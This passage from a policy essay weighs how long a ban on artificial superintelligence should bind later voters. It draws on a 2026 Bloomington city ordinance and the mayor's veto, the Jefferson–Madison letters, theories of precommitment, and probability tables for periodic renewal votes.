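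The draft was also lopsided, because five of the nine council members could have imposed the 95% rule. Still, a later council could probably have repealed the ordinance by an ordinary vote, since legislatures generally can't bind their successors. The rule would have worked mainly by discouraging attempts at repeal.

The council amended the draft before the final vote, partly to narrow its scope and address worries that it might affect ordinary AI users (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (WBIW, 2026) describes the final version as a temporary measure to make up for the lack of state and federal laws, and doesn't mention the 95% rule. The council may have removed the rule, since it would make little sense in a temporary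 measure.

The ordinance passed 7–0 on 4 November, with two members absent. It would prohibit distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city. On 19 November, Mayor Kerry Thomson announced that she would not sign it. In her statement (WBIW, *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29*, 2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them. She was especially troubled that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity.

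In Indiana, an ordinance counts as vetoed if the mayor neither approves nor vetoes it within ten days, so Thomson's inaction stopped a ban that no council member had voted against. Under the US Constitution, by contrast, a bill that the president ignores for ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law if Congress is still in session.

Overriding the veto takes six of the council's nine votes. Indiana Public Media's *City council fails to override mayor’s veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure* (2026) reports that a July vote to override the veto of an annual street closure failed 4–4, with one member absent. The council had originally passed the closure 5–4. The council's first chance to override the superintelligence veto was on 2 December, and unless six members voted to override, the city has no ban. Rollo had told Askins that he was still optimistic about agreeing on a version the mayor could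 sign.

### Jefferson and Madison

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He argued that if a man could burden his land with unlimited debts, the man's heirs would in effect belong to his creditors, and that a generation had no more right than a man to leave such debts behind. He then extended the argument to laws and constitutions.

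Jefferson used the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon to work out how long a generation's decisions could last. They implied that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He wrote that a law enforced for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson foresaw the objection that each generation could repeal the laws it disliked. He thought the power to repeal was not enough, because factions, bribery and representatives' private interests could prevent a majority from using it. He considered a law that expired by itself easier to control. The difficulty of passing controversial bills in Congress suggests that he had a point.

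Madison, answering in February 1790, worried that a government that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and that there might be a gap before people agreed on a new one. He also thought the living could owe something to the dead. Debts might pay for defeating an invader or for improvements that later generations would enjoy, and he thought it fair to ask those generations to share the cost. He argued that people tacitly consent to existing laws by not repealing them. Without tacit consent, he thought, even majority rule would have no basis, because each new member of society would first have to agree to obey the majority.

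Madison's first two arguments favor a long ban. A gap between bans could be disastrous, and a ban that prevented extinction would benefit later generations more than any bridge or canal. But his third argument works only if repeal is possible. If more than 95% of registered voters had to agree before a ban could end, its survival would not be evidence that people consented to it.

Jefferson's 19 years would be longer today. He assumed a constant population, in which new adults become the majority once half of the original adults have died. People now live longer, but the world's adult population is also growing, so new adults will outnumber the original ones well before half of the originals have died. On current projections, people who are now too young to vote or not yet born will make up most of the world's adults in roughly 28 years. This would take about 17 years in Nigeria and 40 in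 Japan.

Those figures include everyone who could have voted. If turnout in a world referendum were 60% at every age, people who had voted on the ban would be a minority of adults within about eight years.

### Tying the hands of later voters

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain precommitment, in which people restrict their future choices because they expect to choose badly. Today's voters might similarly fear that a later public would give up a ban for the promise of enormous wealth, or in a panic about a rival country.

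Elster later doubted that the Ulysses story fitted politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations. Ulysses bound only himself, and he could expect to be grateful afterwards. Most of the people bound by a century-long ban would never have asked for it.

The American political theorist Stephen Holmes gave a better defence of binding later voters in a 1988 essay on precommitment and democracy. He compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which limit what people can do with words but make speech possible. A generation that inherits working elections and courts doesn't have to invent its own, so it has more power to govern itself. On this view, a majority may bind later majorities if doing so preserves their ability to make decisions.

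Holmes's argument is probably the strongest democratic case for entrenching a ban, since extinction would end self-government and rule by a superintelligence might make voting pointless. But the argument applies only while superintelligence threatens self-government. If researchers found a way to keep it under human control, an unrepealable ban would restrict future voters without protecting their ability to govern themselves.

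Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that binding later voters is usually nothing like tying Ulysses to the mast. He imagines Bridget, who is torn between religious beliefs. One day she settles on a faith, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key, telling the friend never to return it. Months later she has serious doubts and asks for the key. Taking the car keys from a drunk driver helps him act on his own better judgement, but refusing to return Bridget's key just favours one of her opinions over another.

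A future public might want to lift the ban because it had been won over by a company's promises, and today's voters would be right to worry about that. But if it had spent 30 years studying new evidence, it would know more than today's voters, and there would be no reason to prefer their judgement. Requiring a 95% majority sets the same threshold in both cases. A delay works somewhat better, because a panic often passes within a few years, while good evidence usually still holds.

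In *Freedom and Time* (2001), the American legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld argues that people govern themselves partly by making commitments and living up to them over many years, as someone does in a marriage or a career. He rejects the idea that self-government means doing whatever the present majority wants. A nation can also make and keep such commitments, because it lasts longer than any of its members. A country's old constitution can therefore belong to its present citizens even though none of them voted for it.

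Rubenfeld's theory might justify a long-lasting ban in a country with a continuous constitutional history. It gives less support to a global ban, because humanity has no shared constitution and few traditions of acting together. A global ban could become a shared commitment only if later generations came to see it as their own, which would be more likely if they had regular chances to reconsider it.

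### Votes to renew a ban

A ban could require reauthorization, meaning that it would lapse unless a scheduled new vote renewed it, instead of binding later generations. Suppose there is a vote every 20 years, and each one has a 10% chance of ending the ban. The chance that the ban survives five votes is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The last column of the table gives rough figures based on population projections.

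| Years since adoption | Chance that the ban is still in force | Adults who were old enough to vote on it originally |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | About 60% |
| 40 | 81% | About a third |
| 60 | 73% | About a tenth |
| 80 | 66% | Under 1% |
| 100 | 59% | None |

By the second review, the original electorate would be a minority. A renewal then would give the ban the consent of people who had no part in adopting it.

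More frequent votes would create more chances to end the ban. With a vote every ten years and the same 10% risk each time, the ban would have a 35% chance of lasting a century. But the risk at each vote would probably be lower, because opinion has less time to change in ten years than in 20.

The calculation also assumes that the ban has the same risk of ending at each review, whatever happened at earlier ones. Suppose instead that the ban is equally likely to be one that stays popular and is always renewed, or one that has a 20% chance of ending at each review. The risk at the first review is still 10%, but the chance of surviving all five is 66%, because each renewal makes it more likely that the ban is the kind that stays popular.

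The number of votes needed matters far more than the timetable. In the next table, support for the ban averages 60% and varies from one review to the next, falling below half one time in ten. (The calculation uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points.)

| Rule at each review | Chance that one review ends the ban | Chance that it survives five reviews |
|---|---|---|
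| Two thirds must vote to continue | 80% | 0.03% |
| 60% must vote to continue | 50% | 3% |
| A simple majority decides | 10% | 59% |
| 60% must vote to repeal | 0.5% | 97% |
| Two thirds must vote to repeal | 0.03% | 99.8% |

Public opinion is the same in every row, yet the ban's chance of lasting a century ranges from almost zero to almost certain. Anyone who chose a supermajority rule for the reviews would have more influence over the ban's future than the voters, which is a strong reason to use a simple majority.

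Even then, somebody has to decide what happens if no vote takes place. The US ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons", passed in 1994, was due to expire after ten years. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, but only as part of a bill that then failed. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed that September. Legislators could end this law by doing nothing, whereas Jefferson thought expiry would protect majorities from obstructive legislators.

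Scheduled votes can also keep a law in force for a long time. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament has renewed the legislation for the armed forces ever since, with a gap of about three years around 1700. It now passes a new Armed Forces Act every five years. Renewal is easy because nearly everyone wants the country to have an army, and renewing a ban on superintelligence could become as routine if nearly everyone kept wanting the ban.

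### If one lapse is enough

A country can survive a few years without a law on its army. Supporters of a permanent ban can object that a superintelligence ban is different, because one lapse might be enough for a company to build something nobody could switch off. On this view, a 59% chance that the ban survives five reviews means a 41% chance of disaster.

The objection is serious, but 41% is the chance that the ban ends, and it could end without disaster. If superintelligence were always built after the ban ended, the total risk of extinction over the century would be about 1.2% if superintelligence had a 3% chance of causing it, and about 20% if it had a 50% chance. The danger therefore depends on why voters end the ban. They might end it because researchers had found a safe method, which would make the risk small, or because they were tired of waiting.

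A ban's sponsors could reduce the risk of a hasty repeal by requiring two simple-majority votes, a few years apart, to end the ban. Sweden has long had a similar rule for changing its constitution, which requires parliament to vote twice with an election in between. If the first vote in each review had a 10% chance of going against the ban, and the second vote confirmed that result half the time, each review would have a 5% chance of ending the ban. The ban would then have a 77% chance of surviving five reviews. Unlike a two-thirds rule, the two-vote rule would not let a minority keep the ban in force against a lasting majority.

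The ban should also stay in force until the votes are held, so that it can't lapse because a legislature is busy or deadlocked. To keep governments from prolonging the ban by cancelling the votes, the law could allow only one short extension and require an independent electoral body to hold the votes before the extension ends.

Some risk would remain, because a majority could make the same mistake twice. Ending the reviews would not remove that risk. If most people in a powerful country came to oppose a ban they could not lawfully end, their government could leave the treaty or quietly stop enforcing it, and one such country might be able to build a superintelligence on its own.
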